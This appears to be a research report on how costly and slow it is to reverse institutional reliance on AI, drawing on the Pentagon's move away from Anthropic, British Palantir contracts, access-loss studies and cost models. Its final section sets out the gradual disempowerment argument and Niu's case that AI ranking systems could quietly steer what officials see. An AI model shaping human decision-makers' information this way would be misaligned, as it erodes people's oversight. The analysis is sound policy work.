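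Estimates of how long the change would take varied widely. Joe Saunders, the head of a company that sells security software to the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department's chief AI officer said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start replacing the products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some smaller organisations moved faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that defence start-ups were replacing Claude within days of the announcement.

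The department also planned for cases where it could not find a replacement in time. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* describes a memo that allowed exemptions for critical national security work with "no viable alternative". Units that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risks. Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. A procurement lawyer said this would be hard for most of them because they might not know whether their software contained Anthropic code.

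Some officials delayed because they expected the dispute to end. Suppose moving costs an office 100, and there is an even chance of a settlement before the deadline. If the office waits, it can expect to spend 50 instead of 100, plus any extra cost of moving in a hurry. It has a reason to wait, like the firm that stays in a market at a loss in case revenue recovers. The courts added to the uncertainty. According to MeriTalk, a judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August in a challenge to broader federal restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the department's designation.

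On 10 September, after both deadlines had passed, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago".

On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also cites several people who said Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. They described it as embedded in Maven, which Kahn said would have made it difficult to remove quickly. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's account.

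Even the October statement may not mean that all use had ended. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the department was using Claude at all. He answered that it was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities, or for anything Anthropic refused to allow, which does not rule out other uses.

If the October statement is accurate, the department took just over seven months to leave its supplier and finished more than five weeks after Hegseth's original deadline. That was much faster than Saunders estimated, possibly because alternatives were already available. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the classified networks. The department also controlled many of the approvals it needed, and its leaders could order staff to switch. A company without that authority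 might take longer, though it would probably face fewer security checks.

It is less clear how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, but he was defending a decision he had supported. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Neither comment can replace a comparison of the models on the same tasks.

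The department replaced Claude mainly with other companies' AI, so its experience is evidence about changing supplier, not about going back to working without AI. One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to searching some large datasets manually with tools such as Excel. This shows that people could still do some of the work, but not how much slower they were or whether the whole department could have kept working that way. While the department was becoming less dependent on Anthropic, some of its managers were making AI a routine part of the job. Another official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office.

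### Two Palantir systems in Britain

Two British government contracts with Palantir show how leaving a supplier can take much longer than the technical work does. Both are mainly for data platforms, not language models, so they are most relevant to the layers of stored data and workflows.

The first platform supported Homes for Ukraine, a scheme launched in March 2022 to house refugees with British hosts. Tech Trenches reports that Palantir had the system working in nine days and charged nothing for the first six months. The government then signed a £4.5 million contract, followed by one for £5.5 million. According to UKAuthority's *DLUHC retains Palantir as IT supplier for Homes for Ukraine programme*, which cites the National Audit Office, the housing department had planned to switch suppliers because it expected better value, but changed its mind.

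The department began building its own replacement system in the summer of 2024. MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026), the department's account of the project, says the team had less than a year to build the system and transfer three years of data. The team moved the data in stages so it could check each one, and ran training sessions for local councils. The new system opened in September 2025, and the department says it is already saving millions of pounds a year.

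The department used Palantir's system for about three and a half years, but for most of that time it had not started to leave. Replacing the system took little more than a year. The project also benefited from what staff had learned while using Palantir's system, including three years of research into what users needed. Building a good replacement in 2022 might have been harder, even though there was much less data to move.

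The other platform, the NHS Federated Data Platform, connects data held by health organisations across England. NHS England awarded the contract, worth up to £330 million, to a group led by Palantir in November 2023. In its *Contract explainer*, NHS England says it committed to only three years, from March 2024 to March 2027, with options to extend the contract to a maximum of seven. The contract lets the NHS export its data at any time and includes terms for moving to another supplier. Patient records remain in separate systems, and the NHS owns the products it commissions, but Palantir owns the underlying software, Foundry.

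The option to leave in March 2027 became known as the break clause. NHS England had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if it did not intend to extend the contract, according to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of parliament (Powell, 2026). Two parliamentary committees recommended leaving, but on 16 November the health minister James Frith told parliament that the contract would continue until March 2029. According to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*, the government will start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027, in a process lasting about 18 months.

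The break clause was hard to use largely because that process takes so long. To choose a new supplier by March 2027, the government would have had to start by September 2025, when the original contract was only 18 months old. Waiting until the notice deadline in December 2026 would have delayed the choice until about June 2028, leaving a 15-month gap. europeanpowell's *One end date is not an exit* reports that the campaign group Foxglove argues the government could have left anyway, because the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If Foxglove is right, that support would have covered the gap, though the NHS would still have depended on Palantir during it.

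The new timetable could cause the same problem. If the process begins in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the government will choose a supplier in January 2029, two months before Palantir's contract ends. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the process will begin in late 2027, which would put the choice after the contract ends. The government would then need an extension or transitional support to avoid an interruption.

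The harm an earlier exit would have done is hard to judge. Ministers concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to a Financial Times report cited in The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract*. But the article cites a claim that 52 of the 139 hospital trusts officially using the platform had not used any of its applications. Those trusts would have lost little by leaving, while a hospital that schedules its operations with the software could have faced serious disruption. Because there is a single national contract, the government has to allow for the hospitals that depend on the software most.

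### When AI does the migration work

AI can also make it cheaper to leave a supplier, because much of the work is rewriting software. In 2026, for example, Bun's developers used AI to port Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to another programming language. Anthropic owns Bun, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the project.

Bun is also a favourable case because its developers know what the program should do and can run the same tests on the old and new versions. With an old payroll system like the one described earlier, AI can help to read the code, but someone still has to decide which of its oddities are mistakes and which reflect an agreement with a union.

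Faster programming also doesn't remove the other causes of delay. If a migration takes 3 months of programming, followed by 9 months of security approvals, data checks and staff training, using AI to cut the programming time by 90 percent shortens the project from 12 months to 9.3. The Pentagon's security approvals and the NHS's 18-month procurement process are delays of this kind. AI helps most when programming takes most of the time, as it may for a small company that needs nobody else's permission to switch.

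### Rules and contracts that make leaving easier

The European Union's Data Act aims to make changing cloud supplier easier and cheaper. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025 and cover many services that companies use over the internet. Under the Act as adopted in 2023, a supplier can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching, including for transferring the customer's data out.

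These rules would help the insurer recover its documents, but they would not rebuild its agents or retrain its staff. The Act is therefore most useful for the lower layers, and it still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Narayanan and Kapur, however, expect suppliers to create switching costs mainly at the higher layers. They recommend setting portability standards before customers have much to move, and argue that competition authorities have so far concentrated on the lower layers.

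Open protocols standardise how AI connects to other software. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to give AI systems a common way to use outside tools and data. If the insurer has linked its AI to 20 internal systems with one supplier's own connectors, it may have to replace all 20 when it leaves, whereas it can keep connectors that follow a protocol both suppliers support. It would still have to check how the new model behaves when using them.

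A customer can also keep a second supplier ready, as the Pentagon now intends to do. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. But a second supplier only helps if it can keep operating when the first is stopped. Tech Trenches reports that in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for all customers, and that one of them returned 19 days later. A European company that kept another American supplier in reserve could lose both to a similar order.

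As the NHS contract shows, a break clause is only useful if the customer can have a replacement ready when the break takes effect. Before signing, a buyer could work out when it would need to start replacing the service. If procurement takes 18 months and migration 12, it has to start 30 months before the break. In a contract with a three-year initial term, that is only six months after the service begins, when there may be little evidence of how well it works. The buyer could ask for a later break date, or for a guaranteed period of support at a fixed price after the contract ends.

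Very low introductory prices deserve particular caution. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to US federal agencies for one dollar for a year. Palantir had provided the Homes for Ukraine system free at first, and a senior British official wrote to the company about offering services at little or no cost "to gain a commercial foothold". The one-dollar offers could still be good value for an agency that only uses a chatbot to draft letters, since it would have little to move afterwards. But if an agency spends the year building workflows that would cost $300,000 to replace, its supplier could then charge $100,000 a year more than a competitor for three years before the agency would save money by leaving.

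## How quickly reliance on AI could become costly to reverse

How soon reliance on AI becomes hard to reverse depends on what people would have to undo. An office can cancel a chatbot subscription within days, but a hospital that stopped training doctors to work without AI might need ten years to train new ones who can.

### Clocks that run at different speeds

| What ties people to AI | Typical time | Cost of leaving as time passes |
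|---|---|---|
| Contracts and integrations | One to three years for a contract, months to replace integrations | Falls as a contract runs out, rises as customers connect more systems |
| Redesigned workflows | A year or more for one large system, decades for an industry | Rises with each redesign |
| Chips | Five or six years of use | Falls quickly |
| Data-centre buildings | 25 to 40 years of use | Falls slowly |
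| Grid connections and power stations | About five years to connect, about 40 years of use | Falls slowly, and other customers can take over the supply |
| Training new workers | Months for some office jobs, ten years for some doctors | Rises as experienced staff leave |

Contracts expire soonest. The one-dollar deals with US federal agencies lasted a year, and the Pentagon changed supplier in just over seven months. Michael Garland, a government procurement lawyer, worries about customers who keep renewing. In April 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs signed a contract for Microsoft software worth $930 million a year, and he fears that thirty years of renewals could turn the one-dollar deals into similar contracts. The price alone is not evidence of lock-in, because the department would have to pay somebody for office software. Garland makes a stronger point about standards. Email moves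 freely between suppliers because its standard dates from 1982, before any supplier was big enough to block it. Competing office programs took about two decades to work together, and still do so imperfectly.

Workflows take longer to undo because people have to design, test and teach the replacement. The British housing department needed little more than a year to replace one refugee system, while American factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

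Company accounts give a rough idea of how long AI equipment lasts. At the start of 2025, Meta began to spread the cost of most servers over five and a half years. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. Buildings last much longer, up to 40 years in Amazon's accounts and up to 25 in those of Alphabet, Google's parent company. These periods are accounting conventions, and an owner may run a chip for longer if replacing it isn't worth the cost.

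Electricity supply is slow to build. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken almost five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. The station might then run for 40 years, the lifetime Tong and colleagues assumed. But building a power station does not commit anyone to using AI, because a town short of electricity could use the power if a data centre closed.

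All this equipment affects users mainly through the price of AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* puts big technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at $5 trillion by 2030. It cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to make this worthwhile, compared with about $50 billion at the time. If revenue falls short, the owners will lose money, but it will still be worth running the data centres as long as customers cover the operating costs. Customers could then get cheap AI for several years, which would make giving it up less attractive.

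Training takes longest in professions that people learn by practising under supervision. An American gastroenterologist typically spends four years in medical school, three in general hospital training and three learning the specialty. Skills can fade much faster than people learn them. In Lambiotte's uncalibrated model, a temporary advantage of about four months was enough to lock a population into AI.

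### How widely and how deeply organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau's biweekly survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that reported using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. On that measure, the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

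An executive order has since led the Bureau to change the question again, from AI to "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two surveys with the new wording found use rates of 24.2 and 25.0 percent. AI use was higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7 percent over the last six surveys before the change.

If use kept growing by about 8 percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2029. The outlook is similar in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where 20.3 percent of firms used AI in 2025 and perhaps 45 percent will by the end of the decade, according to OECD figures reported in Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

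Surveys that ask different questions of different people report much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives themselves used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report on the survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its small-business programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Neither the McKinsey sample nor the Goldman Sachs sample represents all firms.

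How deeply businesses use AI is more relevant to how hard their reliance would be to reverse. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examines which parts of a business use AI and whether AI replaces work or assists with it.

| Survey | Organisations using AI | How deeply they use it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 18 percent | 57 percent of users have it in three or fewer functions, and 66 percent use it only to assist with tasks |
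| @IT, on the four-country survey | 69 percent | 89 percent report no effect on productivity |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Nearly 90 percent | At most 12 percent are scaling up agents in any one function |
| The Tribune, on Goldman Sachs's survey | 86 percent | 15 percent have fully integrated it into their core operations |

AI agents are spreading mainly in large organisations. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 percent of organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling them up somewhere in the business, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. Almost a third of all respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding agents. Building their own software makes them less dependent on software vendors, but an organisation that can maintain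 its new programs only with AI has another reason to keep using it.

AI companies report the heaviest use in programming. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. Google said in April 2025 that well over 30 percent of the code its engineers submitted included AI suggestions they had accepted. Both companies sell AI and produced these figures themselves, and the figures measure different things. Neither measures whether the engineers could still do the work without AI.

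### Why a count of users does not measure dependence

In May 2026 the US General Services Administration, which negotiated the one-dollar deals, announced that 3.4 million government users had gained access to AI through its agreements. Garland points out that this is slightly more than the estimated size of the federal workforce. The figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they rely on AI.

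Users' own accounts of how much they depend on AI may be unreliable. In a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, 78 percent of small businesses that used AI said limiting access would slow their growth. According to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), 75 percent also said it would hurt their profits. Business owners have a reason to say this if they think their answers might influence regulation, and few have tested whether it is true.

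A better measure compares what people produce when AI suddenly becomes unavailable with what they produced before they had it. Suppose a clerk settled 100 insurance claims a month before using AI and now settles 120.

| Monthly rate during an outage | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 110 | The clerk learned something from AI that lasts without it |
| 100 | The clerk has lost the benefit of AI and nothing else |
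| 85 | The clerk's skill has faded, or the office's procedures no longer work without AI |

Output falls during the outage in all three cases, but the clerk is worse off than before adopting AI only in the last case. To judge how hard reversal would be, researchers would also have to measure how long the shortfall lasts.

### What happened when people lost access

Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Economists who used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing and developing code, reached different conclusions.

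*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, but the effect was short-lived. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used data on over 36,000 developers to compare the four days before the ban with the four days after it. According to *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), that study found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT.

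Bonabi and colleagues compared Italian programmers with those in France and Portugal over about four months. They found that losing access reduced productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4 percent, and that programmers took up fewer new programming languages. Less experienced programmers lost the most productivity, the opposite of the earlier result. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to study work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. Some Italians may have evaded the ban with software that hid their location, although Bonabi and colleagues found that this was unlikely to have changed their results much.

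ChatGPT had been available for only four months when Italy banned it, so programmers had had little time to forget how to work without it. The studies probably measure the loss of the tool's benefit, as in the example of the clerk whose output falls from 120 to 100. They are weak evidence about the effects of a similar ban today, because programmers now use far more capable tools for more of their work.

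More recent evidence comes from blockchains, which publicly record when traders release new trading programs and when those programs trade. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched these records to a registry of 5,868 service failures at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer traders than expected released new programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The shortfall was similar two days later, and the number rebounded on the third day. Programs already running kept trading as usual.

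This suggests that traders relied on AI to write the programs but not to run them. Wu could not observe which traders used AI, so the conclusion depends on the timing. The rebound also suggests that traders postponed work until the service returned, which they could not do if the service ended permanently.

Some workers have kept part of the benefit of AI during an outage. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept working at their faster pace when it failed.

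Two experiments suggest that how people use AI affects how they perform later without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the improvement from using AI on a task carried over to follow-up questions without it, with no sign of harm. But in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had asked AI for complete solutions gave up more readily afterwards than those who had used it to aid their understanding or had not used it. Participants chose how to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Both experiments measured performance soon after AI use, so they cannot show the effects of years of reliance.

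A break from AI may also weaken the habit of using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), participants who had temporarily given up AI still reported using it less two weeks after they were free to resume. Their usage records also showed a fall, but it was too small to rule out chance. An organisation could use a planned break to learn more about its own work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied knowledge workers during four days without language models to find the gaps this left in their working practices.

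### A calculation for one department

Consider again the insurance company that uses AI to settle claims. Its claims department has 100 people, each of whom costs $100,000 for 50 working weeks a year. The company wants to know how long it could still afford to return to settling claims without AI. Assume that:

- Staff who did the job before AI need a five-week refresher course, which costs $10,000 each.
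- Staff hired since then have only worked with AI and need 25 weeks of training, which costs $50,000 each.
- Ten experienced people leave every year, and the company replaces them with newcomers.
- The department redesigns more of its procedures every year, and each year's changes would cost $200,000 to undo.
- The company waits for its AI contract to end, so it owes the supplier nothing.
- It would pay up to $4 million to go back.

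The table shows the cost of going back in millions of dollars.

| Years of AI use | Refresher courses | Training newcomers | Undoing redesigns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

The cost reaches the company's limit after five years. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects that date.

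| Assumption | Years to the limit if halved | Years to the limit if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| What the company would pay | 1.7 | 15 |
| Cost of training a newcomer | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Number of people who leave each year | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Cost of undoing a year's redesign | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Cost of a refresher course | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The date when reversal becomes too expensive depends most on how much the company is willing to pay, which in turn depends on how much harm AI is doing. After two years, the company might put up with a minor nuisance because removing AI would cost too much, but it might still be able to escape a disaster after ten. Among the costs of reversal, training matters most. A department whose work takes a few months to learn has much longer to reverse course than one whose work takes a year to learn.

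Going back also becomes slower. Suppose anyone who can do the job unaided can train one newcomer at a time. For the first five years, enough experienced staff remain to train all the newcomers at once, which takes 25 weeks. After eight years, 20 experienced people would have to train 80 newcomers. Even if each newly trained person immediately taught another, this would take three rounds, or 75 weeks.

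The company might instead leave the jobs empty and let AI do the extra work. To replace the AI with staff after five years, it would have to recruit 50 people as well as train them, and then pay them a total of $5 million a year. Changing to another AI supplier would avoid most of these costs.

### Reasons to expect reliance to grow slowly

Few firms have let AI replace their staff so far. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. Job cuts have also been less common than predicted. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the coming year as reported a reduction a year later.

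Many firms also have little to lose by giving up AI. Only 37 percent of McKinsey's respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025. However, giving up AI could still be expensive for a firm that has not profited from it. The firm may have passed the gains on to customers because of competition, or reorganised around a tool that proved disappointing.

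Existing ways of working can be locked in too. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models why hospitals install AI without reorganising around it. Its main example is software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A doctor can use it to finish paperwork sooner and change nothing else, which Ercole calls partial adoption. In genuine adoption, the doctor also reorganises appointments to see more patients. This works well only if the booking system, administrative staff and other doctors change as well.

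In the model, a doctor gains by moving from partial to genuine adoption when

α·Φ(e) > (c − c_P) + (b_P − b_G).

The left side is the doctor's share, α, of the gains that appear once enough of the clinic has reorganised. On the right, c and c_P are the costs of genuine and partial adoption, and b_G and b_P are the direct benefits of each to the doctor. Effective adoption, e, counts each partial adopter as a fraction of a genuine one.

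Suppose partial adoption costs a doctor 1 and brings a benefit of 3, while genuine adoption, which means reorganising, costs 5 and brings a direct benefit of 2. Reorganising is then better for the doctor only if it also brings more than 5 from the shared gains. If a doctor's share is worth 8 once effective adoption passes 60 percent, each doctor would get 5 if all of them reorganised, compared with 2 under partial adoption. But a doctor who reorganised alone would get −3. If a partial adopter counts as a fifth of a genuine one towards effective adoption, half of the doctors would have to reorganise before the rest gained by joining them.

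The doctors must also trust the hospital to share the gains. If they expected a share of 4 instead of 8, they would have no reason to reorganise even if everybody else did.

Ercole's model also has a mechanism that could make change hard to undo. While effective adoption is above the threshold, the cost of genuine adoption falls as people get used to the new arrangement and forget the old one. This cost never rises again. If it fell by 10 percent a month, it would halve from 5 to 2.5 in about seven months. If the attempt then failed, the next attempt would need to offer doctors only 2.5 from the shared gains.

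Ercole assumes this permanent fall in cost and does not calibrate the model to data, but the model helps to explain how widespread use can coexist with little dependence. While doctors use AI only for their notes, the clinic's old way of working is still in place and returning to it costs little. Once enough doctors reorganise their work, the cost of reversal could rise quickly after barely changing for years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. After the researchers accounted for these differences, use by individual workers was not linked to job cuts.

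The short life of chips also limits how long existing equipment can sustain reliance on AI. If customers left, data-centre owners would stop buying new chips, and within about six years most of the installed ones would be past the end of their accounting lives. For reliance to continue, owners have to decide to replace the chips long before the buildings or power stations wear out.

### Collingridge's dilemma

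Going back would cost the insurer least in the first year, when it knew least about how AI would affect its work. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee which effects will be harmful. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

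AI is an example of how little can be learned from early figures. In late 2025 the Census Bureau's old series suggested that AI use at the largest American firms had fallen sharply, and Mint's article took this as a sign of weak demand. On the new measure, use among these firms then rose through 2026. Firms' own short-term forecasts have been better, and TechInformed describes a US government study that found they had become more accurate by late 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. But a firm that correctly predicts its use of AI may still have no idea what it would cost to stop.

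Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover early and correct cheaply. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he argued that technologies are inflexible when they come in large units, take a long time to build, require a lot of capital and depend on special infrastructure. By those standards, a data centre with its own power station is inflexible, unlike a monthly chatbot subscription.

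One objection is that people often know about a harm early and still fail to act. A British factory inspector reported the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. Better information would not have been enough in that case, because the people who knew about the danger lacked the power or the will to stop it.

Late control can also succeed. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and by the 1970s refineries and car engines around the world depended on it. Governments nevertheless phased it out, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. The phase-out took decades, and people breathed in lead in the meantime.

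Collingridge's advice can also conflict with increasing returns. A government that divides its support among several technologies keeps its options open, but people then gain experience with each one more slowly, and the government may end up with several mediocre technologies instead of one good one.

Keeping the option to go back also costs a single organisation money. The insurer could train all new staff to settle claims without AI when they join. After five years, it would have spent $2.5 million to reduce the cost of going back by $2 million, so it would lose money even if it were certain to go back. But it could go back faster, because all its staff would need only five weeks of training instead of up to 25.

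Keeping a usable record of the old procedures could be better value. If the record costs $20,000 a year and halves the $200,000 cost of undoing each year's redesign, it is worth keeping as long as the chance of going back to the old procedures is above 20 percent.

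## Whether society could lose the ability to reverse its reliance on AI

An insurer that has lost its claims handlers can hire people who trained elsewhere, but a whole society has nobody outside to hire. It could therefore return to working without AI only if it still had the people, money and authority to do so. Some researchers argue that reliance on AI would erode all three while making reversal more expensive.

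### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The best-known version of this argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, people would have less to bargain with. They might keep the vote, but their governments would have less reason to listen to them. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed its owner.

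Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people's influence over society. Combined with later papers, their work also supports an argument about reversal:

1. Competition makes it rational for each firm and state to rely on AI.
2. The more they rely on it, the more it would cost to go back.
3. The governments and agencies that would have to order a reversal come to depend on AI for revenue, information and administration.
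4. Fewer people are able to do the work themselves.
5. So society becomes less able to reverse its reliance as the cost of doing so rises.

### Competition between firms and between states

A firm that has people make its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster. Firms can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train.

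Kulveit and colleagues add that governments tax and regulate human labour more heavily than AI. Suppose a person does a job for 100 and the employer pays another 30 in payroll tax, while AI does the same job for 115. The firm saves 15 by using AI, even though the person uses fewer resources. The payroll tax isn't a use of resources, since it only moves money to the government. Military and economic rivals put similar pressure on states to use AI.

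Governments can change these incentives. A tax of 20 on the AI would raise its cost to 135, and the firm would go back to employing the person for 130. But foreign competitors might not pay the tax. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to delay the shift to AI at best, because firms and states gain more from evading them as AI becomes more useful.

Rival states sometimes agree to restrain themselves despite the pressure of competition. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the example of the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Limiting AI may be harder because AI systems, unlike missiles, often earn their owners income.

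### Uneven dependence and open models

The earlier sections support the claim that reversal costs rise with reliance, at least where organisations redesign their work and stop training people to do it without AI. But these costs rise much faster in some industries than in others. Suppose it would cost 10 to remove AI from each of eight industries and 200 to remove it from each of two others. If the harm is in one of the eight, society needs to spend only 10, even if the 480 needed to remove AI from all ten looks prohibitive.

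Uneven dependence is less helpful if the most dependent industries are those everybody else needs, such as electricity or banking. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that essential institutions may fail together if they share models or infrastructure.

Rival suppliers and open models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier for customers to change supplier. If a hospital's supplier shuts down, for example, the hospital can run an open model on its own computers. But these alternatives do little to help it work without AI.

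Releasing a model openly can protect customers from their suppliers, but it also makes a dangerous model harder for a government to withdraw. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that needed 10,000 or more specialised chips to train may run on just a few. Once thousands of people have copies, nobody can verify that they have all deleted them. Barnett therefore rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse, but society's dependence on AI as only "difficult".

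### Governments that depend on AI

Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, 10% from AI companies and 30% from other sources. If AI replaces many workers, those shares might become 20%, 50% and 30%. Withdrawing AI would then put half of the revenue at risk instead of a tenth, at least until people were back at work.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on each token of AI output, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should introduce the tax before they lose interest in their citizens' needs. The tax could support people who lose their jobs, but it would also give governments a reason to keep AI use high.

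The comparison with oil-rich states has two weaknesses. *Position* wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when both are fairly rich countries. Norway also has large oil revenues, but it has a responsive democracy, which it established before it found the oil. Dependence on AI revenue might therefore do less damage where citizens already have strong political rights.

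Governments could also come to depend on AI for information. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws a parallel with Tang China, where emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Niu argues that AI systems that rank documents and draft recommendations could gain similar influence while officials kept the formal right to decide. Officials might then be slow to learn that their reliance on AI was causing harm.

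Niu tested part of this argument with data from 2016 to 2024. Countries with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These governments could have dealt with failures out of public view, or they could have had fewer failures, so the data cannot establish that the use of AI keeps problems hidden.

The remaining form of dependence is administrative. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by spring 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. This count does not measure how many of those tasks the agencies could still do without AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a speculative scenario, set around 2049, in which dependence grows because an agency that has lost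 expertise delegates more to AI, and so loses more expertise.

Dependent institutions have nevertheless changed course when they had to, as the United States did when it lost its supply of natural rubber and the Pentagon did when it removed Claude. In an emergency, a government can borrow, requisition equipment and override normal procedures.

These cases do not refute the whole argument. The loss of rubber was sudden and obvious, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about harm that people may not recognise until late. The Pentagon only had to change supplier.

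### Fewer people who can do the work

People can lose skills by relying on AI, as the studies of doctors suggest, but they may also decide never to learn them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Suppose professional training costs 200 and raises a person's income by 20 a year for 30 years, or 600 in total. A student who thinks AI will take over the job after five years would expect to gain only 100, so would not train. If most students think this way, employers will soon be short of staff and have to use AI, even if it is not as good as the students expected.

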